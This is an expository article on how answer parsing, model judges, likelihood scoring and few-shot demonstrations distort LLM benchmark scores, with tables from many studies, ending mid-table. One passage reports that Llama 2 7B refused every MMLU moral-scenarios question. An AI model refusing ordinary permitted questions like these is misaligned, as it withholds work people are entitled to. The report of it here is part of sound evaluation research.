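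| Model | ARC-Challenge | CoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 98.4% | 47.8% | 40.6% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 6.7% | 54.2% | 22.6% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.0% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Falcon 3 1B | 5.1% | 20.6% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3 1B | 5.0% | 31.2% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3 3B | 8.1% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
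| Llama 3 8B | 0.1% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 97.6% | 41.4% | 6.3% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |

Larger models within a family generally fail less often, but failure rates also differ greatly between families. On ARC-Challenge, the failure rate is 97.6% for EuroLLM 1.7B and 0.0% for SmolLM2 1.7B, a model of the same size. The type of test also matters, since EuroLLM 1.7B used the requested ending on most GSM8K problems.

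In a typical parse failure, Llama 3 1B was asked what the abbreviation ISA meant in a passage. It correctly answered Identity Structure Analysis and explained the term in a long sentence, but left out the words "Final answer:".

Many of the failures on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, probably occur because long solutions reach the token limit. On the 2024 problems, the parse-failure rate was 83.3% for Qwen3 0.6B and 50.0% for Qwen3 32B, although both models nearly always used the right ending on GSM8K. The published rates don't separate solutions that were cut off from completed answers in the wrong form.

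### Answers lost after parsing

The comparison step can reject a correct answer even after the parser has found it. When Falcon 3 7B wrote "Final answer:" followed by 45 in a LaTeX box, the software failed to match it with the reference answer, 45. Multiple-choice tests required an exact match with the option letter, so a reply that also included the option's text would probably fail too.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues calculated how many points of accuracy each model lost at each step. These are the results for ARC-Challenge, with the change in rank among the 36 models.

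| Model | Parse-failure rate | Points lost in parsing | Points lost in matching | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 97.6% | 28.2 | 1.5 | Down 1 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 98.4% | 22.9 | 0.3 | Up 1 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.0% | 0.0 | 57.2 | Down 7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0 | 31.2 | Down 2 |
| Llama 3 3B | 8.1% | 6.5 | 8.3 | Down 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.1% | 0.0 | 38.1 | Down 11 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.1% | 0.1 | Gained 0.2 | Up 5 |

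The parse-failure rate is a poor measure of how much the scoring underestimates a model's ability. For EuroLLM 1.7B, the regex found no answer in 97.6% of outputs, and 28.2% of all outputs contained a correct answer that it missed. About 29% of the unparsed outputs were therefore correct, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so bad formatting hid little ability on this test.

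SmolLM2 1.7B always produced a parseable ending, but the comparison rejected most of its correct answers. On ARC-Easy, which has simpler questions, it lost 79.2 points this way. Anyone who saw the low score next to a parse-failure rate of zero would naturally conclude that the model didn't know the answers.

Large models also lost places in the ranking under regex scoring. Qwen3 32B fell by an average of 17.6 places across the six multiple-choice tests, while Gemma 3 4B rose by 6.2. Gemma's scores hardly changed on these tests, and it rose because other models fell. On the maths tests, Llama 3 70B fell by 13.3 places, mostly because of parse failures.

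These results apply to one set of rules. A better comparison, such as accepting the first letter after "Final answer:" and ignoring the rest, might avoid many of the scoring errors. But evaluators often choose such rules without knowing which models will break them. The lm-evaluation-harness documentation warns, under *common pitfalls*, that a task's extraction rules may not match a model's output format.

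### Model judges

A judge model takes the question, the output and the reference answer, and classifies the output as right or wrong. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues built a small judge, with 210 million parameters, from an encoder, a type of model that scores text instead of generating it. They trained it on about a million outputs labeled by Nemotron.

On multiple-choice tests, the judge agreed with Nemotron's labels 97.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the regex. Agreement for the judge and the regex was 89.2% and 73.0% on questions about a passage, and 93.9% and 87.3% on maths. Using the judge only when the regex found nothing takes less compute, but agreement on the three kinds of test was only 90.5%, 75.2% and 89.9%, because many of the errors occurred when the regex did find an answer.

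Nemotron supplied both the training labels and the labels used to test the judge, so the judge might have learned Nemotron's mistakes. The researchers give a formula for estimating agreement with people instead. If a method agrees with Nemotron with probability *a*, and Nemotron agrees with people with probability *r*, then the method agrees with people with probability

*ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*).

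The first term covers cases where the method agrees with Nemotron and Nemotron agrees with the person. The second covers cases where the method disagrees with Nemotron and Nemotron disagrees with the person. Because there are only two possible labels, the method and the person must agree in those cases too. With *r* = 0.975, the multiple-choice figures become 95.3% for the judge and 86.9% for the regex.

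The formula assumes that the method's disagreements with Nemotron are independent of Nemotron's disagreements with people. That may be false for a judge trained on Nemotron's labels. But even if the judge had copied all of Nemotron's mistakes, its agreement with people would fall only to 95.2%.

Small general-purpose models make much worse judges. Without special training, Qwen3 0.6B agreed with the labels on ARC-Challenge only 50.2% of the time, about chance level. Qwen3 14B reached 99.1%, and accuracy levelled off at around 10 billion parameters. Letting the judges reason before deciding did not help.

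*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B made 86 errors under strict scoring on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. After a judge model, phi4-mini, reviewed them, 24 remained, which raises accuracy from about 79% to 94%. Phi4-mini has only 3.8 billion parameters, so some of its decisions may be mistaken. Gemma's remaining error rate was at least 1.7 times that of the other models profiled, so formatting did not explain the whole gap between Gemma and those models.

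Evaluators can also use a model only to extract answers, then check those answers with ordinary code. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to extract values such as ticket prices from replies. Human checkers found it right for 96.5% of values from Qwen3 4B and 98.5% of those from Mistral Small 24B. The difference is small, but extraction errors could make the smaller model look worse than it is, and the paper warns that its estimates may be biased.

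Validating a judge only on large models is risky. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compared a regex and a judge with 1,200 human annotations, all for outputs from models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. That check is sensible for large models, but their outputs probably include few of the echoes and loops that small models produce.

### Reading a sample by hand

A hand check can be small, like the one Khatun and Brown used to estimate that their parser was 95% accurate. If a person reads 100 randomly chosen outputs and finds no scoring error, the true error rate is probably below about 3%. That is enough to rule out a fault like the leaderboard's colon, but not to separate two models whose scores differ by one point.

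Whoever checks the outputs should sample accepted and rejected ones separately. Rejected outputs can contain answers the parser missed, such as those that led to the parser correction in Dwivedi and Soni's news study. Accepted outputs can contain errors that the parse-failure rate omits, where the parser took a number from run-on text or a letter from echoed text. Two people should read some of the same outputs, because it is not always obvious whether an answer is correct. Of the 80 cases in which people and Nemotron disagreed, a third involved answers that could reasonably have been judged either way, and 19% were human reading errors.

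### What a report should disclose

A score of "60% on GSM8K" can refer to quite different tests. lm-evaluation-harness looks for hash signs or the last number, while Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, from a collection of tests published by the UK government, uses ten demonstrations by default and asks for a last line beginning "ANSWER:". A reader who wants to separate format from ability needs to know:

- the full prompt, including the demonstrations and any chat template
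- the stop sequences, the token limit and how many outputs reached the limit
- the parser's code, including which match it takes and what it does when it finds none
- the comparison rule, or the judge model and its prompt
- for each model, the parse-failure rate and the accuracy over all outputs under both a strict and a lenient parser
- how many outputs someone read by hand, and how many scoring errors they found

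In the example with 100 articles, a reader could compare the strict and lenient scores and see that format accounts for 20 of the 52 points the model lost under strict scoring. Neither this comparison nor scoring the probabilities of the options, which needs no parser, would show why 15 outputs had no answer.

Publishing the raw outputs, saved before the software cuts them, also helps. When Hugging Face investigated DROP, it could re-score the run-on outputs by cutting the saved texts at the first line break. But it could not repair the decimal answers, because the stop sequence had ended generation before the model wrote the remaining digits.

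## What does scoring answers by probability hide?

An evaluator can avoid parsers by using likelihood scoring, in which the software reads the probability that the model assigns to each allowed answer and picks the most probable one. The model generates no text, so a code fence or a run-on cannot spoil the result. For the same reason, the score does not depend on whether the model would ever have written any of those answers.

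### Letters and answer texts

Likelihood scoring has two common forms. In the letter form, the prompt lists the options, as in this invented question:

```
Question: What do green plants need to make sugar?
 A. soil
 B. sunlight and carbon dioxide
 C. darkness
 D. salt
Answer:
```

The software runs the model once and compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. In the cloze form, the prompt contains the question followed by "Answer:", without the options. The software adds each answer text to this prompt in turn and computes its probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

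Every factor in that product is below 1, so long answers tend to get low probabilities. Suppose "soil" gets 0.02 and "sunlight and carbon dioxide" gets 0.005. A raw comparison picks "soil". Evaluators often correct for length by dividing the natural logarithm of the probability by the number of characters:

score(*a*) = ln P(*a* | *q*) / (number of characters in *a*)

Here *q* is the prompt and *a* is the answer text. Character counts include the space before each answer, so "soil" has 5 characters and scores −3.91 / 5 = −0.78. The longer answer has 28 characters and scores −5.30 / 28 = −0.19, which is higher, so it wins.

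Some evaluators divide by the number of tokens instead. Others use ln [P(*a* | *q*) / P(*a* | "Answer:")], which compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after the bare word "Answer:". This comparison compensates for phrases that are improbable in any context.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, compared these corrections on 15 base models with five demonstrations in the prompt. On OpenBookQA, a four-option science test, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia scored 20.2% with no correction, 28.6% per character, 30.4% per token and 40.4% relative to "Answer:". Guessing would give 25%, so the same model can score below chance or well above it depending on the correction. None of the corrections is best on every test. On ARC-Easy, OLMo-7B scored 69.6% with the "Answer:" method and 78.9% per character. On yes-or-no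 questions, dividing by characters favours "yes" because it is one letter longer than "no".

### The scorer always returns an answer

Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.0004, 0.0003, 0.0002 and 0.0001. The scorer reports "A". The four add up to 0.001, so a model sampling its next token at these probabilities would write something other than these letters 99.9% of the time. If the software rescales the four to add up to 1, "A" gets 40%, which looks like a moderately confident choice.

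Some scoring code returns a result even when it finds none of the answer options. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), models simulate answers to survey questions. The code reads the 20 most probable first tokens and keeps only the option letters. If it gets no usable probability for any of them, it assigns every option the same probability. A model that did not answer the question would then appear to simulate a population split evenly across the options.

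A simple check is to add up the probabilities of the allowed options before any rescaling. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, also worked out when the missing probability cannot change the choice. Suppose the best option has 0.55 and the runner-up has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, the runner-up would reach only 0.45. In general, the choice is safe if

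1 − (sum over the options) < P(best option) − P(second option).

In the example with A to D, the left side is 0.999 and the right side is 0.0001.

A model can assign a high total probability to the allowed answers and still choose poorly among them. With one demonstration, listing the options in the prompt greatly raised this total but lowered the accuracy of two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie (about 6.7 billion parameters).

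Results of the check vary widely. Khatun and Brown found almost no probability on the allowed letters in 17 of their 26 small models. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) reports very little probability outside the allowed tokens in scenarios such as dice rolls and coin flips. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), instruction-tuned models mostly put more probability on the relevant tokens than their base versions did. Evaluators therefore need to add up the probabilities on the allowed tokens for their own models and prompts.

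### Why a model can fail on letters and pass on texts

Gu and colleagues ran both forms on every model. The table shows some of their results with five demonstrations. MMLU has questions from 57 academic and professional subjects. Guessing gives a score of about 25% on both tests.

| Base model | ARC-Easy, letters | ARC-Easy, texts | MMLU, letters | MMLU, texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.0% | 63.4% | 26.5% | 31.1% |
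| StableLM2-1.6B | 69.6% | 75.3% | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| OLMo-7B | 27.0% | 78.9% | 28.3% | 40.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.3% | 80.6% | 28.0% | 42.1% |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 83.6% | 81.5% | 54.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 92.4% | 86.6% | 66.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 97.7% | 89.6% | 79.8% | 60.7% |

Falcon-7B's cloze scores show that it has learned a lot of school science, though its letter scores alone would suggest it has learned none. In the cloze form, the right answer is a natural continuation of the text. The letter form also requires the model to match each option to its letter, a skill that next-token prediction on ordinary text trains less. Five demonstrations with a balanced mix of letters did not give the weaker models this skill.

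OLMo-7B-0424 learned to answer multiple-choice questions by letter during training. Its letter score on MMLU stayed near chance for about 400 billion tokens, then overtook its cloze score. The older OLMo-7B, which is the same size, never learned to do this, while StableLM2 did with 1.6 billion parameters, so size alone does not determine whether a model learns it.

The cloze form understates the ability of strong models because they never see the competing options, and an answer such as "none of the above" makes no sense without them. Mixing the two forms can also distort comparisons. With 25 demonstrations on ARC-Challenge, the Open LLM Leaderboard scored answer texts and put Llama 3 8B less than one point ahead of Llama 2 13B. Meta scored letters and got a gap of 11 points.

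Scoring answer texts instead of answer letters can change which model ranks higher. In *Arabic Stable LM*, Alyafeai, Pieler and colleagues (2024) scored their 1.6-billion-parameter chat model at 45.5% on an Arabic version of MMLU using answer texts, against about 31% for Qwen2 1.5B. Qwen2 1.5B was ahead when they used letters.

Gu and colleagues recommend running both forms and reporting the higher score. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a model knows, but readers can't tell from the higher score alone whether the model can answer with a letter.

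### Choosing the form for each question

The better form also depends on the task. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Without demonstrations, the models averaged 89.1% on ARC-Easy with letters and 62.6% with texts. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a story, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with texts. Demonstrations narrowed these gaps, but even ten often did not close them.

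Lee and colleagues then used the target model's results on training questions to train a classifier that chooses the form for each question. With no demonstrations, this raised Qwen3 0.6B's score on WinoGrande, a two-option test, to 81.2%, 28.3 points above the better of the two fixed forms.

The gain may be partly an artefact. The paper lists "the index of the answer" among the classifier's inputs. If this means the correct answer, the classifier could choose the letter form whenever the model already favours the correct letter. A model that always prefers "A" would then get those questions right without understanding them. When Lee and colleagues trained the classifier on human judgements about which form suits a question, average scores fell on eight of nine tests.

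### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Instruction-tuned models can usually write an answer, so evaluators can check the probabilities against it. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) did this for six models on MMLU, using prompts that gave no demonstrations and asked for only a single letter. It compared the most probable option letter at the first position of the reply with the option chosen in the written reply, which a trained classifier identified. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), added Gemma 7B.

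| Instruction-tuned model | Different choice | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

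Two methods can have similar accuracy but disagree on many questions. Their scores for Mistral 7B v0.1 differ by less than one point, but the methods gave different answers on 15.1% of questions.

Refusals are one cause of mismatches. Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, but the first-token method still recorded an answer to each. On public opinion questions, where refusals were common, its mismatch rate reached 66.2%.

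Another cause is that the model may not start its response with the answer letter. Llama 2 models start with a space token, and Gemma 7B usually starts with "Answer:". Wang, Hu and colleagues therefore took the probabilities from a later token for these models. This made the choices slightly more consistent when the researchers reordered the options, but the written answers were still more consistent. For Mistral 7B v0.2, which mostly starts with the letter, the two methods were equally consistent.

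An example in the prompt can make the mismatch worse. Wang, Ma and colleagues added a format example with placeholder text that ended in "Answer: C". On the opinion questions, the first-token method then gave "C" about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32.1% when the prompt told the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly. This suggests that a few-shot prompt could shift the letter probabilities much more than the written answers, although the placeholder was not a real demonstration.

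The problem persists in newer models. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models without demonstrations. Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.1% on MMLU by letter probability, but its most probable first token was a valid letter on only 9.5% of the questions. When they began the model's reply with a phrase leading up to the answer, that share rose to 99.3%.

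Llama's letter score rose only to 68.4%, so the original ranking had already captured most of what Llama could do on this test. The same phrase raised Gemma 2 9B's letter score from 33.9% to 72.1%. Gemma's original score was low mostly because of where the software looked for the letter, and a reader could not have known this from the score alone.

Scoring by probability can overstate or understate how well a model does on written answers. On a cybersecurity test in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probability and 45.7% on written answers. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%, so which model ranks higher depends on the scoring method.

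### The case for likelihood scoring

Defenders of probability scoring argue that it measures knowledge apart from format. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) points out that there is no parser to miss a correct choice and no random sampling to change the score between runs. The method also made sense for early base models, whose output was often impossible to interpret. It is still useful for small models in training, because the probability of a correct answer can rise before the model can write it. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) uses likelihoods because accuracy can be too noisy or insensitive to show progress in small models.

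Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this argument in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*. They turned each question and option into a statement, such as "Green plants need salt to make sugar", and checked whether the model gave the true statement the highest probability per token. They also asked the same questions directly and parsed the written answers. Across 95 open models of 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, small models often did much worse when asked directly than when ranking statements, while large models did much better when asked directly. One would expect this if small models contain knowledge that they cannot express in the requested form.

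However, this argument does not justify the letter form. In a control with 51 models, Bondielli and colleagues included the question and all the options in the prompt, then ranked the options. Accuracy grew with model size much as it did for written answers. Ranking options this way seems to require some of the same skill as answering a multiple-choice question. Ranking statements also has a weakness, because most models assigned almost equal probabilities to the top two statements, and small changes in wording could reverse their order.

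A model that ranks answers reliably may still write a bad one. When software scores a long answer, it gives the model the correct earlier words at every step, but a model writing its own answer has to continue from any mistakes it makes. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), the adapted Llama-3.2-3B gave the reference answers clearly higher probability than Qwen2.5-3B did, but the two models' written answers matched the references about equally well.

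### What the scores can show about a few-shot prompt

An evaluator could take the news prompt with its two demonstrations and rank the four category names by probability after the last "Category:". This would show whether the model gives "World" a higher probability than the other three. It could not show whether the model would keep writing after the label, because the software stops at the end of the label. If the model would have repeated the cup final article instead of giving a label, the only sign would be a low total probability for the four names, and the answer could still count as correct.

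Likelihood scoring is more informative when the evaluator repeats it with different numbers of demonstrations and also collects written outputs. If demonstrations improve the ranking of the labels, they have helped the model tell the categories apart or corrected a bias towards one label. If the ranking stays the same but the labels' total probability rises, the demonstrations have mostly conveyed which answers are allowed. The written outputs show whether the model stops after the label.

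Ranking the four labels by probability could show why a single demonstration greatly improved Llama 3.1 8B's score in Dwivedi and Soni's news study, which left that question open. If ranking the labels with no demonstrations gave a score about as high, the gain came mainly from format.

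## Do more examples repair the format or break it?

In 2022 experiments by Min and colleagues, putting random labels in the demonstrations did little damage, which suggests that demonstrations mostly convey the layout and the set of possible answers. Even labels that were always wrong kept 92% to 100% of the demonstrations' benefit in three of four comparisons, which used models of 774 million and 6 billion parameters. Four demonstrations were much better than none, but going beyond eight added little. Min and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up the layout and the labels from a few examples, and that more examples would mainly help it learn which texts go with which labels.

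These results came from label probabilities, not written answers. Three of the smaller base models, with 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters, also did no better than guessing on many of the classification tests, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) is a harder test of whether models learn from the labels. It swaps them consistently, so that every positive review in the demonstrations is labelled "negative". A model that learned this rule would swap its own answers too. According to the paper's subtitle, small models "cannot flip their labels". The models wrote their answers this time, but the measures exclude every output without a recognisable label, so they don't show how often the format failed.

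### Splitting the gain

*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of the benefit comes from format. Four instruction-tuned models wrote answers to nine classification tests, including AG News, with zero or five demonstrations. Only one of the four, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, is small.

They sorted the outputs into three groups. Some fell outside the set of labels, such as "neutral" when the only options were positive and negative. Some named an allowed label in a wording that the parser did not recognise, such as "no-entailment" for "not entailment". The rest were valid. Long and colleagues then split the change in accuracy between zero and five demonstrations into three parts, where *N* is the number of test items:

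- label set = (right answers gained when outputs moved into the set − right answers lost when outputs moved out of it) / *N*
- wording = (right answers gained when the wording became recognisable − right answers lost when it stopped being recognisable) / *N*
- discrimination = (wrong answers that became right − right answers that became wrong, among outputs that were valid both times) / *N*

Suppose a model classifies 100 articles. Without demonstrations, 30 outputs fall outside the label set, 20 have unrecognised wording and 50 are valid. With five demonstrations, all 100 are valid. Of the 30 that were outside the label set, 24 are now right, so the label set contributes 24 points to accuracy. Of the 20 with unrecognised wording, 15 are now right, so wording contributes 15. Of the 50 that were already valid, 4 changed from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong, so discrimination contributes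 −2. Accuracy has risen by 37 points, although the model has become slightly worse at telling the categories apart.

The label set and the wording contributed positively for every model and test. On AG News, the label set contributed more than wording and discrimination combined, and discrimination was negative for all four models. Wrong labels in the demonstrations reduced discrimination but hardly affected the share of valid outputs, which helps explain why Min and colleagues found that wrong labels did so little damage.

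The method probably overstates the effect of format. If an output moves from outside the label set to the right label, the method attributes the whole gain to the label set, even if the demonstrations also helped the model decide what the article was about.

Long and colleagues also found that listing the allowed labels in the instruction improved average performance about as much as five demonstrations. This suggests that demonstrations should matter less when the instruction already names the labels, although the news study by Dwivedi and Soni is a counterexample.

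### From no demonstrations to eight

Dwivedi and Soni named the four categories in every prompt. The table shows the F1 scores of their five models with up to eight demonstrations.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, first parser | 0.796 | 0.542 | 0.366 | 0.304 | 0.256 | 0.513 |
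| Llama 3.3 70B, second parser | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |

The only small model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, gained far more from its first demonstration than any other model, then lost almost all of that gain between five and eight demonstrations. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.82 to 0.91 with two demonstrations and 0.49 to 0.62 with eight, are too far apart for the choice of articles to explain the drop. However, these intervals do not account for the choice of demonstrations, and the study used one fixed set for each count.

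The longer prompt is unlikely to have overwhelmed the model's context capacity, although Dwivedi and Soni think it did. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) give the model's context window, the longest text it can take in, as 128,000 tokens, and eight short news articles come to perhaps a thousand. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on a different classification task, where it did best with 10 to 20 demonstrations and did not collapse at eight.

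Dwivedi and Soni also describe the outputs at eight demonstrations as malformed, but they give no parse-failure rate for this model and show none of its outputs. Other causes are possible. They sorted the demonstrations by category, so a balanced set of eight ends with two examples of the same label, which might push the model towards that label. The model also ran on a free hosting service with strict rate limits, and failed requests would lower the score if the software recorded them as empty answers.

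The figures may also contain an error. The paper's ranking lists an average F1 of 0.681 for Llama 3.1 8B, but the model's six scores average 0.748. The listed and calculated averages match for the other four models. Until someone repeats the measurement, the collapse at eight demonstrations is weak evidence that more examples break the format.

### What the parser correction can explain

The second parser raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B at every number of demonstrations. According to Dwivedi and Soni, the first parser failed on sentences that contained a label, and the model wrote more such sentences as the prompt grew. The first parser's failure rate rose from 19.5% with no demonstrations to 76% with five but fell to 51.5% with eight, so prompt length alone cannot explain the failures.

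The printed code does not fit the explanation either. Both parsers ignore capitalisation and search the whole output for "World", "Sports" and "Business", so they can differ only on spellings of "Science/Technology". Only about a quarter of the articles belong to that category, so if the model had given this label to three quarters of all articles, its corrected F1 could not have been 0.785.

The original scores therefore probably came from different code, perhaps a parser that accepted only exact matches and would reject "World." because of the full stop. If so, the model's answers may have been much closer to the requested format than the 76% failure rate suggests.

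The second parser takes the first label it finds, so it can pick the wrong one from a long answer. Such errors might explain part of the drop in the corrected score from 0.907 with no demonstrations to 0.635 with two. But the score was lowest at two demonstrations, and if long answers were the main cause, it should have been lowest at five, where the first parser failed most often.

Dwivedi and Soni offer another explanation for the same curve, proposing that one or two demonstrations make the large model reason about the examples and that five or more bring it back to short labels. Their explanation has the same problem, because the first parser's failures peaked just where the model was supposedly returning to short labels. Checking the raw outputs would probably settle the question.

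### Seven categories in Ukrainian

In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) tested 12 open instruction-tuned models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on two tasks in Ukrainian. The models had to sort 204 news texts into seven topics and predict which of seven outcomes each of 196 court cases had. The paper does not give the number of demonstrations but reports that they made the prompts five to eight times as long. The table shows the accuracy of the small models that produced valid output.

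| Model | News, no demonstrations | News, with demonstrations | Court cases, no demonstrations | Court cases, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.9% | 54.4% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Falcon3 7B | 28.9% | 58.3% | 20.4% | 30.1% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 56.9% | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8% | 73.0% | 24.0% | 33.7% |
| Nemotron 8B | 51.0% | 77.0% | 32.1% | 33.2% |

Random guessing among seven topics would score about 14%, so Mistral's 6.9% on the news task is well below chance. The likeliest explanation is that many of its answers were not valid labels and that the demonstrations fixed this, but we can't confirm this because the paper gives no parse-failure rate for Mistral. A model that chose the rarest topic every time could also score below 14%. Ovcharov marks two other models, Falcon Mamba 7B and DeepSeek R1 14B, as having invalid output, but not Mistral. Mistral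 also scored about twice the chance level on court cases without demonstrations, so it could produce valid labels in Ukrainian at least some of the time.

Falcon Mamba's output remained invalid even with demonstrations. Demonstrations also helped the other models much less with court cases than with news. One possible reason is that Ovcharov shortened each legal demonstration to 300 characters, when the original documents typically had 5,000 to 30,000. The court task is also harder, so a model can follow the format correctly and still give the wrong answer.

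Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that lost accuracy on both tasks, by 2.5 points on news and 1 point on court cases, and neither loss was statistically significant. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports larger losses with three demonstrations, but all seven of its models have more than 10 billion parameters. Qwen3 235B's accuracy on case outcomes fell from 93.8% to 67.8%, while Qwen3 32B's rose from 86.8% to 89.7%.

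### The random-text control

Some researchers suspect that demonstrations do harm by disturbing the model's internal representation of the question. To test this, Ovcharov compared hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each position in the text. The comparison used the position where the model is about to write the label. Let *h*(zero), *h*(few) and *h*(random) be the hidden states for a prompt with no demonstrations, one with demonstrations, and one with random text of the same length in their place. Then

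shift from demonstrations = 1 − cos(*h*(zero), *h*(few))

shift from random text = 1 − cos(*h*(zero), *h*(random))

content delta = shift from demonstrations − shift from random text

Two hidden states that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1, which corresponds to a shift of 0. For Mistral 7B, the demonstrations caused a shift of 0.451 and random text caused a shift of 0.205. Ovcharov attributes the difference of 0.246, called the content delta, to the content of the demonstrations.

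Across the ten models with valid output, the content delta predicted how much demonstrations helped on the news task (rank correlation 0.65, *p* = 0.043), but the total shift did not. Models whose hidden states changed more because of the demonstrations' content tended to gain more accuracy, the opposite of what we would expect if the change were harmful.

Ten models is a small sample, and some of the paper's statements disagree with its own table. The paper says prompt length accounts for 40–79% of the shift, but the table gives 11–79% overall and 14–45% for the five small models above. It also says the correlation falls to 0.50 without Granite, the model with the largest content delta. When recalculated from the table, the correlation instead rises to about 0.86, because Granite gained less than most of the other models.

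The correlation is also weak evidence about small models. Among the five in the table above, it is about −0.1, and five models are far too few to establish a link or rule one out. Across all ten models, a simpler measure, accuracy without demonstrations, is more strongly correlated with the gain. The rank correlation is about −0.75, so the models that started lowest tended to gain most. This is partly because a model that starts low has more room to improve. The same pattern would appear if demonstrations mainly repaired a bad format, and accuracy alone cannot separate the two explanations.

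Ovcharov also blocked Llama 3.3 70B from attending to the demonstrations when it chose a label. Accuracy on the news task rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, a gain of seven correct answers out of 204 texts. This was slightly above the 58.3% without demonstrations. The model was compressed to 4-bit weights, and the experiment included no small models.

### Number formats

The best evidence that demonstrations repair format comes from a task whose answer format is easy to show but awkward to describe. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with numbers written in different countries' formats. The same value can appear as 922,436.38 in the United States, 922.436,38 in much of Europe and 9,22,436.38 in India.

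The model could answer in any number format in the easier condition, but had to use the question's format in the harder one. For example, the sum of 22 436,447 and 4 359 had to appear as 26 795,447, with a space between groups of digits and a comma before the decimals. A third condition added two solved problems in the same format.

Requiring answers in the style of the question greatly lowered the accuracy of the small instruction-tuned models, particularly Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Two demonstrations largely reversed this drop, and often raised the accuracy of Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B above its level in the easier condition. The models could evidently do much of the arithmetic already, although OLMo 3 7B stayed below 40% in every condition.

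Demonstrations may have helped the model interpret the input as well as produce the output. The number "4.359" could mean either 4,359 or a little over four, and a solved problem in the same style can show which is intended. That would explain how accuracy could exceed that of the easier condition, which had no demonstrations.

Reddy and colleagues also tried naming the decimal marker and the separator in the prompt. For the four larger models, this hint had almost no effect, while two demonstrations raised accuracy by 20–60%. Long and colleagues, by contrast, found that instructions worked about as well as demonstrations. The results may differ because a model can copy a list of labels from the instruction but has to apply a number style to a new number.

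### Function calls

In function calling, a model turns a request such as "book the shortest flight to London" into a structured command that software can run. *Small Models, Big Tasks* (Kavathekar, Donakanti and colleagues, 2025) tested five models of 1.3 to 3.8 billion parameters on 5,000 such requests. The prompt described the required JSON format and included either no examples or three.

| Model | Training | Valid JSON, 0 demonstrations | Valid JSON, 3 demonstrations |
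|---|---|---|---|
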